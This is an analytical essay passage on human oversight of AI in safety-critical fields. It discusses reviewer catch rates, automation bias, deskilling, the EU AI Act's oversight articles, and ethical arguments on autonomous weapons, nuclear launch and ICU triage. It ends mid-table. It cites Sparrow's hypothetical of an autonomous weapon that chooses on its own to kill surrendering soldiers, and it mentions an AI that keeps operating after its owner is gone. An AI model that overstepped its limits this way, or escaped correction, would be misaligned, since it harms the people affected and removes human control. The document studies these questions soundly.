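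The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Other evidence suggests it is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed diagnostic accuracy significantly below its usual level.

People may defer to advice in general, not just to advice from machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who wrote all the advice themselves and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI advice. A hospital that replaced its AI with a human adviser would still have this problem, though a single AI can give the same wrong advice to thousands of doctors.

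### Does more information help?

Showing an AI's sources should make its errors easier to catch. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 dermatology doctors. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answer and citations from an AI system called CORA. They judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

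But citations also made wrong answers more persuasive. In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. The doctor kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no citation seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so other differences between the questions could explain part of this gap.

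The published counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, which is better than the doctors did with its help. Considered as reviewers of CORA, the doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where it was wrong, a catch rate of 34%. But they gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right, or 10%. Putting these rates into the formula gives

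remaining error = 0.125 × 0.66 + 0.875 × 0.10 ≈ 17%

compared with 12.5% if the doctors had accepted every answer. These were benchmark questions, and a doctor in a clinic can examine the patient and learn things the AI doesn't know. The result is still a warning against assuming that human review must reduce errors.

Other trials give similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both groups did better than doctors using conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

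Explaining an AI's output doesn't reliably stop reviewers from over-relying on it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research that found explanations can increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it when checking the output is easier than doing the task from scratch. For example, a doctor can check an arrow pointing to a broken bone at a glance, but a paragraph on why a patient will probably develop sepsis gives the doctor little to check without redoing the assessment.

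### Time, authority and motive

Hurried reviewers do not always defer to AI more often. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathologists estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times, 29 times to a right answer and 38 times to a wrong one. Changes to a wrong answer stayed at about 7% of assessments under time pressure, but the pathologists' errors appeared to get larger. The researchers had too little data for a formal test.

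Reviewers who have enough time on average can also fall behind when many requests arrive at once. Suppose one person remotely supervises 40 driverless taxis, each of which needs a minute of help per hour. The supervisor is busy for 40 minutes of each hour. If a power cut means all 40 cars need help at once, the last one waits 39 minutes. Waymo's remote staff faced such a surge in San Francisco.

A reviewer with formal authority to override a system may still be unable to do so. In the Boeing 737 MAX that crashed off Indonesia in 2018, software that contained no AI kept commanding the nose down, although the pilots countered it more than 20 times. A switch could have stopped it, but the pilots first had to work out what was wrong.

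Reviewers may also have legal reasons to agree with the AI. In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI had found the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. Radiologists therefore take a legal risk when they dismiss a flag they think is wrong, and have some protection if they accept an AI's failure to flag a bleed.

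Stronger motivation reduces misses in some tasks. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that a pledge made people miss fewer rare targets when searching for letters, but not when searching mammograms.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer needs enough skill to see that an output is wrong, but AI can help most where this skill is weakest. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports that AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection to about the level of breast specialists. However, a radiologist who reaches this level only with AI is probably less able than a specialist to notice when the AI is wrong.

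Reviewers may also lose skills that they stop using. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined this at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. Doctors then used the AI in some colonoscopies but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

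The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, and busier doctors may search less thoroughly. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the second period, below the earlier rate without AI. That could mean AI made up for only part of the lost skill, or that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a fifth of their detection rate.

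If reviewers of the AI with a 5% error rate lost skill in the same proportion, their catch rate would fall from 60% to 47%, and the remaining error would rise from 2% to 2.6%. A trial that measures the AI and reviewer together only in their first month would not detect this rise.

### The operator in Tempe

The Uber operator in Tempe had the authority to brake at any moment and a strong reason to pay attention, since she was in the car. She still looked away from the road for about a third of the drive. The NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her.

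The operator of Uber's test car had to watch for a rare event on a route that Uber's cars had driven thousands of times, and Uber gave her little help. The software did not warn her when it detected an emergency, and it sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one the previous autumn. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings from a camera inside the car, so they did not notice how operators behaved. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its test cars and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

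Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The threat of punishment did not keep her watching the road, although it may be fair to hold the reviewer responsible.

### Two critics of human oversight

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, predicted much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. She cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't watch closely for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators who only monitor also lose the skills they need to take over, which they have to do in abnormal situations, when the task is hardest. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which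 seldom need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She suggested that operators practice regularly, with the real controls or in a simulator.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people cannot do what most of them expect. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, and lets the people who chose an algorithm shift the blame for its errors to those who operate it. Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves its use.

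Green wrote about government decisions, in which errors can stay hidden for years. His conclusion is less certain for plant operators, who may have other instruments to compare with a wrong reading. The medical experiments support his demand for evidence. They also show why someone can doubt oversight and still favour using AI. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' experiment caught only about a third of CORA's errors, but they did better with it than without it.

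### AI as a second check on people

An AI can also check a person's work. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that an AI shouldn't be rejected for laboratory safety just because it identifies fewer than 70% of hazards. Suppose a researcher misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 30%. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 6% (0.2 × 0.3). Radpour expects an AI's misses to differ from people's because an AI doesn't get tired at night or grow used to a danger it sees every day.

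The calculation assumes that people act on the AI's warnings and stay as alert as before. Radpour acknowledges that the gain depends on how people respond, and that the most dangerous situation is when they defer to an AI that is wrong. If the researcher relaxed and spotted only 60% of hazards, the two together would miss 12%, which is still better than 20%. The benefit would disappear only if the researcher's detection rate fell to one in three. It would also shrink if the researcher and the AI tended to miss the same hazards. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which could lead people to ignore the AI.

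The MASAI trial is stronger evidence for this arrangement, because radiologists using AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists did in ordinary screening. The AI improved detection overall, despite any automation bias it caused.

*Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites previous research which found that people rely too heavily on an AI's marks, especially when the marks appear at the start. This over-reliance is weaker when a clinician makes an initial decision before the AI acts as a second reader. The first reading takes more of the clinician's time, which reduces any saving in labour.

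### Designs that help

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial of a warning signal with 72 doctors who had training in AI. The doctors diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models, and ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

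Researchers had inserted the errors, which may have made them unusually easy for the three rating models to detect. Different language models often make the same errors naturally, and a green light on one of these shared errors could make a doctor even less likely to question it.

Another approach is to make errors seem less rare. Becker and colleagues gave 102 students letter-search tasks in which one display in ten contained the target. In some blocks they added 50 known targets or a short run of displays in which half contained the target, and told people afterwards whether they had been right. Both methods improved detection of the real targets without a noticeable rise in false alarms. But in further experiments, the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. Airport security already does something similar by projecting images of weapons into scans of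 passengers' bags.

It is uncertain whether planting test cases would help in hospitals. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read the scans. Also, an airport knows what a gun looks like, but an organisation reviewing AI outputs can plant only the kinds of AI error it has already discovered.

Planted errors are still useful for measuring reviewers' catch rate. If reviewers catch 18 of 60 planted errors, their catch rate is about 30%, and probably between 20% and 43%. That estimate is precise enough to show that the hospital can't rely on a safety case that assumes a 60% catch rate, provided the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

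### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The maker must build in suitable measures or identify measures for the organisation using the system to carry out. The measures have to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable the people in charge of oversight to:

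- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or bring the system safely to a stop.

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two articles directly address information, skill and authority. They address time less directly, perhaps through "support", and do not explicitly address the reviewer's motives. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act normally requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for cancer scans or gas alarms.

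The duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias looks weak given the Pakistani trial, in which doctors accepted wrong advice even after 20 hours of training. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that it is. But the article sets no minimum catch rate and does not expressly require anyone to measure one, so a company could provide clear instructions, an override button and a trained reviewer without knowing what share of errors the reviewer catches.

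## Reasons not to use AI even when it is accurate

Weak human oversight matters less when an AI makes fewer errors. A common defence of human decision-makers is that they notice errors machines miss. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, the legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) expect this defence to "wear thin" as the technology improves. Anyone who wants to keep AI out of a role permanently therefore needs a reason that would hold even if the AI were accurate.

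### The equal-accuracy test

If an AI system made mistakes no more often than the best person doing the same job, some reasons not to use it would disappear. Better engineering could therefore remove those reasons. The remaining reasons either need a different answer or have none.

Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) use a test of this kind to compare human officials with an AI that decides applications for financial aid. They suppose that the two are about equally accurate and make the same types of error in similar proportions. An even stricter test also requires the errors to affect the same people.

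| Reason against using the AI | If the error rate is equal | If the errors are also of the same kind and affect the same people |
|---|---|---|
| It misses too many hazards | Gone | Gone |
| It makes strange errors that nobody can anticipate | Remains | Gone |
| Its errors fall on people who are already worse off | Remains | Gone |
| Its errors cannot be undone | Remains in part | Remains in part |
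| Nobody is responsible for its errors | Remains | Remains |
| People are owed a human decision | Remains | Remains |
| The people at risk have not agreed | Remains | Remains |
| People lose the skill to manage without it | Remains | Remains |

Testing an AI's accuracy requires a right answer to compare its outputs with. A gas detector's output can be checked against whether there is a leak, but lawyers can disagree for years about whether a court decided a case correctly. *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* reports that some commentators think legal decisions are too indeterminate for anyone to show that a machine judge is more accurate than a human one.

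The test also excludes objections to the task itself. Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023) describes how the American Institute of Architects banned its members from designing execution chambers. The institute objected to the task, not the quality of the designs. Someone who objects to executions has the same objection whether a person or a machine carries them out.

### Nobody to hold responsible

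In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has not malfunctioned or mistaken the target. It might have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should face trial when an AI does it.

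1. Using a weapon in war is permissible only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers can't justly answer for this attack, because they could neither predict nor control the choice.
3. The commander can't either, because the order to deploy the weapon did not determine which target it chose.
4. The weapon can't answer for it, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it.
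5. Using such a weapon is therefore wrong.

Sparrow argues that requiring someone to answer for each death is the minimum respect owed to the enemy. Killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, he says, and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. The requirement is also practical, since courts can't deter war crimes without someone to prosecute.

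Sparrow's argument applies to fewer machines than his paper's title suggests. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can make choices but can't bear full responsibility for them. He thought the weapons of 2007, however, were closer to long-range artillery, for which the commander remains responsible even when a shell misses its target.

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible only for what they control, and that a machine's operating manual transfers control from the maker to the operator by telling the operator what the machine will do. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict its behaviour. One of his examples is a lift that learns traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. Matthias thought it unrealistic to avoid such machines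 and wanted new ways to assign responsibility instead.

*Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility anyone bears under the leading theories and how much people strongly feel someone should bear. Critics can therefore argue either that someone is responsible after all or that the feeling is mistaken.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, make both replies. They use Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers against him. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, is responsible for killings by the children he armed, however independently each child acted. Likewise, a person who gives a learner the keys to a car and doesn't supervise is negligent, even if the learner is partly competent. Anyone who deploys a nearly autonomous weapon would be responsible in the same way.

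Simpson and Müller also argue that people already accept some deaths for which nobody is to blame. Suppose engineers build a bridge to the required standard and it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years. Nobody did anything wrong, because the money for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere. They also distinguish blame from responsibility. A company that sells a useful malaria drug may owe compensation to the few patients who hallucinate after taking it, even though the company is not to blame for selling it. The gas detector in the earlier example is permitted to miss one leak in 500. By the same reasoning, if it misses that leak, the plant's operator may have to compensate the victims even though nobody is at fault.

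The bombing of surrendering soldiers is harder to treat as a blameless accident, because the weapon hit the target it had chosen. Simpson and Müller apply the bridge comparison only to machines whose goals people have fixed, which fairly describes every system discussed so far. Other critics also doubt that there is a responsibility gap for those machines. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a mirage and argues that using AI concentrates responsibility on designers, deployers and operators. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, reduces it to the old problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to single out any one of them as responsible.

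Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing could close the gap by volunteering in advance to accept responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This would answer Sparrow's worry about punishing a commander unfairly, and it would give the relatives of someone killed a person to hold responsible. But the volunteer still couldn't tell them why the weapon killed that particular person.

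Mainz and colleagues argue that a responsibility gap has some value. They say that being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer even if nobody finds out, so letting a machine make the unavoidable errors spares people that harm. They accept that other considerations may outweigh this one. Makers could also abuse the argument to escape liability, and liability gives them a reason to keep their systems accurate. An AI that equals the best human at release may not stay that accurate if nobody is liable for its errors.

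The responsibility argument therefore shows that someone with the power to stop an AI system should accept responsibility for it before it starts, but not that accurate AI must stay out of ordinary safety-critical roles. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes an AI that fails this condition because it keeps working after its owner has gone. People might keep trusting such a system to settle disputes until circumstances changed, and nobody would be there to correct it.

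### The claim to a human decision

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson base their own defence of human judgment on democratic equality instead of accuracy.

1. In a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves.
2. A juror could one day be a defendant, but a machine could not.
3. Machines should therefore not replace jurors, even if their verdicts are more accurate.

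They call this property role-reversibility, and argue that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. In a later paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that judges who could be in the defendant's place are more able to show mercy, which they believe cannot be automated even in principle.

In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility is a means to other ends, which a society with AI judges might reach in another way. For example, one reason to want judges who are subject to the law is that they are less likely to make it cruel. Citizens who write the rules a machine applies have the same reason for restraint if those rules also apply to them.

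In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers four grounds for a general right to a human decision and finds that none supports it: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in participating and hearing reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and harm to others. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. He also suggests that the disagreement is really about when people are involved, since people design every machine and choose its data.

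In one of Huq's examples, an automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, and she was refused housing assistance. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into the result. Her case is a good argument for letting people appeal to a human, but a right to appeal doesn't require a human to make the first decision.

*AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) argues that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which the case for replacing flawed humans with machines neglects. That concern applies to whether a patient deserves priority for treatment, but hardly at all to whether a shadow on the patient's scan is a tumour. Similarly, a pedestrian whom a car is about to hit has no use for an appeal, but the software's decision doesn't depend on the pedestrian's character or claims,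 so it is hard to see what a human decision would add except accuracy.

### Consent and legitimacy

Surgeons ask patients before they operate, but nobody asks pedestrians before a driverless taxi enters their street. The objection from consent runs as follows.

1. People may impose a serious new risk on others only if those others agree to it or can expect to benefit.
2. Many people exposed to an AI system have not agreed to it and don't use it.
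3. A fall in total deaths doesn't justify the risk to someone whose own risk has risen.
4. Deploying the system without their agreement is therefore wrong.

Applied strictly, this would forbid most of modern life, including ordinary cars. Simpson and Müller therefore ask which risks one could justify to each person affected. They start with the philosopher James Lenman's comparison, in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, and add further policies. The letters used for the policies come from their paper.

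| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F prevents more deaths than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die so that others can be safer. The driverless cars in the earlier example have the same fault, because they killed fewer people overall but more pedestrians. G is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer than before, so everyone has a reason to accept it if the fairer H isn't available.

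Simpson and Müller apply this to autonomous weapons, which remove the risk to one country's soldiers but leave the other country's civilians exposed, as in G. They would permit such weapons only if the risk to civilians were lower than from an all-human army and as low as technically possible. They argue that this risk must be compared with the present danger, just as villagers below a new dam should compare the chance that it will burst with the chance of a flood without it.

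This is a good answer to people who object only to the risk, but a weaker one to people who object that nobody consulted them, because people can have reason to accept a policy without having accepted it. *When not to design, build, or deploy* (Biega, Fish and colleagues, 2020) links the question of when not to build a technology to the broader question of how a society collectively decides which technologies it needs. A company that decides alone also chooses what to compare the AI with, what to measure and how much harm is acceptable.

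Consulting the public about an AI tool doesn't always make people safer. Huq reports that in 2018, under pressure from the community, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The city went back to having people choose where to dig, and they found far fewer. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of the digs recommended by such a tool find a bad pipe, compared with 20% of those that people choose. Finding 700 bad pipes would take 1,000 digs with the tool and 3,500 without it, so families would wait longer for safe water. Residents have a right to be heard about such a tool, but the city owes them figures like these before they decide.

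### Losing the ability to manage without it

Staff can lose skill by relying on an accurate AI, as the Polish colonoscopists may have done. If the AI fails or its owner withdraws it, even after years of accurate results, those staff could do the work worse than they did before it arrived.

A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a hospital network has 100 avoidable deaths a year without AI and 80 with it. After ten years the staff have lost so much skill that working alone would mean 200 deaths a year. If *d* is the share of the year for which the AI is unavailable, then

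deaths per year = 80(1 − *d*) + 200*d*

This is below 100 as long as *d* is less than one-sixth, so the network would be better off with the AI unless it failed for more than two months a year. Ordinary breakdowns are therefore a weak reason not to use it.

A bigger problem is that the network can no longer safely give up the AI. If new scanners made the AI worse, so that deaths rose to 150 a year, keeping it would still lead to fewer deaths than going back to staff who are out of practice. The network would be stuck with a system worse than the one it had replaced, and the supplier would have more bargaining power when the contract came up for renewal.

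The usual remedy for dependence on AI is to practise without it. If staff handled a tenth of cases without AI to keep their original skill, the network would have 82 deaths a year instead of 80. Accepting those two extra deaths would keep the network able to withdraw the AI, but patients could reasonably object to being the ones staff practise on. Simulators would reduce the number of extra deaths. Dependence is therefore a reason to plan for withdrawal, and it rules AI out only where people can't keep the skill without causing unacceptable harm.

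Competition can also prevent a country from giving up AI weapons unless others do too. Sparrow expects that once one country has weapons that work without human approval, the speed of combat will push every other country to build them. Each country could then be worse off than if none had built them.

### Unequal burdens

Two systems can make the same number of errors but harm different people. Suppose human doctors in a city miss 50 cancers a year in its rich half and 50 in its poor half, while an AI would miss 20 and 80. The total is the same, but the AI would shift harm to people who already have worse health and less money to deal with it. The argument against using it is that society shouldn't add to existing disadvantage without a very good reason.

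Unequal errors often come from training data with too few examples from the poor half. Collecting more would help, so the argument is a reason to fix the AI. But another inequality remains even when errors are equal. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for an exception that elites enjoy, such as human representation in legal services for the well-off while others get cheaper automated approximations.

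Even if the AI is as accurate as the person, the poor lose someone who can explain the result and hear an objection. People with influence also have less reason to demand repairs to a system they never use. A rule that everyone gets the same service would deal with both problems.

Refusing to use AI may not help people who have no access to a human expert. Matthias describes a program for diagnosing lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist, such as poor rural areas. Requiring an expert to check every result would defeat the program's purpose, because no expert is available there. If the program missed 10% of cancers, it would be worse than a good pathologist but much better than no diagnosis. If people in rich cities opposed it as second-class care, they would be defending a standard that rural patients don't get anyway.

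### Errors that cannot be undone

Some errors, such as those that kill a patient, can't be undone. But if a person and a machine make such errors equally often, irreversibility alone is no reason to prefer the person, because it applies to both.

Even when an AI is accurate, copies of it can repeat an error thousands of times before anyone notices, as with faults in shared software. An AI that acts quickly also leaves less time for new evidence to arrive. Suppose an immediate decision is right 99% of the time, but waiting ten minutes for a second sensor's reading raises that to 99.9%. If acting wrongly would be catastrophic and the delay would do little harm, waiting is far better. Slow human procedures sometimes create such delays without anyone having planned them.

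Engineers can build the same delay into an AI system or release it in stages, so irreversibility is a reason to limit speed and scale more than a reason to avoid AI. It becomes a reason not to use AI at all when a single error would be intolerable and nobody could learn from it and try again.

### The people whom refusal harms

Deciding not to use an accurate AI can also kill people. Kalra and Groves modelled road deaths and found that, in most scenarios, deploying self-driving cars early would save more lives than if regulators waited for nearly perfect ones. The deaths caused by waiting are easy to overlook because nobody can name the people an unused machine would have saved.

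If driverless cars eventually did all the driving in Britain and cut the 1,600 or so road deaths a year by 20%, they would save 320 lives a year. A delay of three years would cost

3 × 320 = 960 lives

This holds however slowly the cars replace human drivers, provided the delay postpones the whole process by three years without otherwise changing it. A slower process spreads the same loss over more years. The loss would be smaller if the government used the delay to make the cars safer, or if the delay prevented an early disaster that would have turned the public against them.

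Some people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, so they could accept the 960 deaths more readily than a smaller number caused by machines. That distinction may excuse a private person who declines to build a driverless car, but it is harder for a regulator to rely on, because protecting people from ordinary traffic is already part of a regulator's job. People killed by human drivers, like those killed by machines, didn't consent to the risk.

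Human decisions also have many of the faults critics find in machines. Doctors and judges can't always explain their choices, and a tired or prejudiced person can give a respectable reason that wasn't the real one. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in criminal courts, notes that the spread of AI tools has made the limits of human judgment easier to see. Anyone who objects to an AI because it is opaque or biased therefore has to show that it is worse than the people it would replace.

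Some defences of human judgment come from people whose jobs depend on it. Huq cites a nurses' union that urged patients to insist on human medical judgment, and a judge who opposed a risk-assessment tool proposed for California's courts, arguing that technology couldn't replace judicial experience. Both may be right, and they know the work better than most critics do. But a profession that says its members do better than AI should be willing to let outsiders compare the results. If it refuses but still demands that patients pay for human judgment, patients have good reason to be suspicious.

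### A weapon that selects its own targets

None of these reasons is enough to keep an accurate AI out of most safety-critical roles. With a gas detector, for example, no one is being judged, the operator can be held responsible, and staff can practise shutting down the plant by hand. The reasons are much stronger when an AI is used to kill people or to choose whose life to save, or when one error could destroy a country.

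A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles is a military use that is easy to justify. It attacks objects rather than people, its crew can limit where and when it operates, and a person would usually be too slow to stop the missiles. A weapon that searches a town for enemy fighters and attacks them is much harder to justify.

Even if an autonomous weapon killed civilians no more often than the best soldiers do, Sparrow's argument about responsibility would be strong only if the weapon set its own goals. Otherwise, the officers who deployed it would be answerable. Sparrow later put more weight on respect. His *Robots and respect* (2016) examines the ethical case for autonomous targeting. A reply by other philosophers, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), summarises his objection: such weapons convey no respect for enemy soldiers, or even convey disrespect. The reply calls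 the contrast with accepted weapons illusory. This seems right, since it is hard to see how an artillery shell conveys respect for soldiers the gunner never sees.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser make the related argument that a machine can't act for the right reasons, and that no one can write moral reasoning down as a set of rules. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both this and Sparrow's responsibility argument, and argues that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. Even if machines can't act for the right reasons, civilians have good reason to prefer a careful machine to a vengeful soldier.

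The arguments from principle therefore don't clearly rule out this weapon, but its makers would struggle to show that it passes the equal-accuracy test. Simpson and Müller leave open whether civilians would be safer. They cite the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who expects that they would be, and Noel Sharkey, who expects the opposite. Peacetime trials can't reproduce an enemy who studies the weapon and disguises fighters as civilians. After an attack, the army that owns the weapon may control the evidence about who died. Leaders might also fight more wars if they risked no soldiers, which could raise total deaths even if each war killed fewer people.

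Requiring a person to approve each attack would help at first, but Sparrow points out that jamming can cut the link to the operator. He adds that a pilot who makes the final decision may depend on an AI to tell friend from foe, so the pilot can repeat the AI's error. Armies should not send such weapons into places where civilians live until independent observers can measure the risk to civilians. This conclusion is based on a lack of evidence, so better evidence could change it.

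### Authority to launch nuclear weapons

Researchers are much less likely to get better evidence about using AI in nuclear launch decisions. Nobody has ever detected a real nuclear missile attack, so they can't measure from real cases how often a machine or a person would recognise one. Engineers can simulate attacks, but only the kinds they have imagined.

False alarms are especially dangerous when real attacks are rare, because most alarms can then be false. Suppose a real attack comes once in 1,000 years on average, and a warning system detects every attack but also raises one false alarm a century. Ten of every 11 alarms would be false. Even if engineers cut false alarms to one in 1,000 years, half of the alarms would still be false. Under the zero-failure bound, they would need 3,000 years without a false alarm to demonstrate that rate.

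In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov had a little time to doubt the warning, and he had a reason to doubt it that came from outside the system. A single case can't show that people are more reliable than machines, and another officer might have passed the warning on as real.

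Supporters of automatic retaliation argue that it prevents war. An enemy has less reason to attack a country if it knows that missiles will launch even if the country's leaders are dead, and those leaders have less reason to launch in a hurry. Submarines that can survive an attack provide much the same protection, and they leave people time to find out what happened. Delaying automatic retaliation also doesn't let a steady toll of deaths continue, as delaying safer self-driving cars does.

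AI should not have the authority to launch weapons of mass destruction, however well it performs in simulations, because a launch can't be undone and there is no way to test the system. A lack of responsibility doesn't explain what is wrong with automatic launch. Sparrow thinks that part of what makes these weapons immoral is that nobody takes responsibility for which people they kill, and this is true even when a president gives the order.

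These reasons don't justify excluding AI from preventing a launch. Suppose people would wrongly order a launch after one false alarm in 100, and an AI with the power to block the order would fail to stop one wrong order in ten. If their errors were unrelated, a false alarm would lead to a launch one time in 1,000. The AI would need separate sensors, because if it relied on the same misleading satellite data, it would often make the same mistake. It might also block an order after a real attack, which would weaken deterrence, and governments would have to weigh that risk against the benefit without good data.

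### Rationing intensive-care beds

In intensive care, unlike in nuclear launch, records of many patients let hospitals learn how accurate predictions are. Suppose two patients need the last bed and an AI predicts their chances of survival as well as the best doctor could.

| Invented patient | Survival without the bed | Survival with the bed | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
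| B | 65% | 80% | 15 points |

If the hospital favours the patient most likely to survive in intensive care, B gets the bed. If it aims to save the most lives, A gets the bed, because the expected number of survivors is then 1.25 (0.60 + 0.65), compared with 1.00 (0.20 + 0.80) if B gets it. Counting years of life might reverse the choice again if A were 85 and B were 30. Even perfect predictions can't settle which of these three rules the hospital should use.

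Using accurate predictions can also compound earlier injustice. Suppose patient A has badly controlled diabetes after years without a regular doctor. The AI correctly predicts that A has a 60% chance of surviving if given the hospital bed, but with regular care beforehand the chance would have been 80%. If the hospital ranks patients by this chance, someone who has already received too little care will receive less again. More training data won't fix this, because the prediction is already correct.

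People therefore have strong claims here to a human decision and to be heard, but these claims apply mainly to the choice of rule. The public can debate a rule before a crisis, when hardly anyone knows whether they will be the patient who needs the bed. The people who choose the rule could later be subject to it themselves, which gives them much of the role-reversibility that Brennan-Marquez and Henderson want from jurors. An AI that applies a published rule may treat patients more consistently than doctors who each use their own.

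The AI's ranking may also spare a doctor some of the burden of choosing who dies, an earlier argument for responsibility gaps that Mainz and colleagues mention. But a family will want to know why their mother didn't get the bed, and "the computer ranked her second" is a poor answer. A named doctor should be able to depart from the ranking when the rule leaves out something important, and should have to record the reason so that others can check for favouritism. The doctor must decide quickly, because a patient may die while the bed is empty. If the hospital refuses to use the AI, someone still has to choose between A and B, perhaps at night and under a rule that neither family has seen.

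## How bans, withdrawals and refusals are decided

A hospital that has doubts about an AI for ranking intensive-care patients can refuse to commission it, wait for better evidence, use it only for some patients, or stop using it after a trial. A law could also forbid its use. Different people make these decisions, and each decision would be reconsidered for different reasons.

| Form of non-use | Who usually decides | What would reopen the question |
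|---|---|---|
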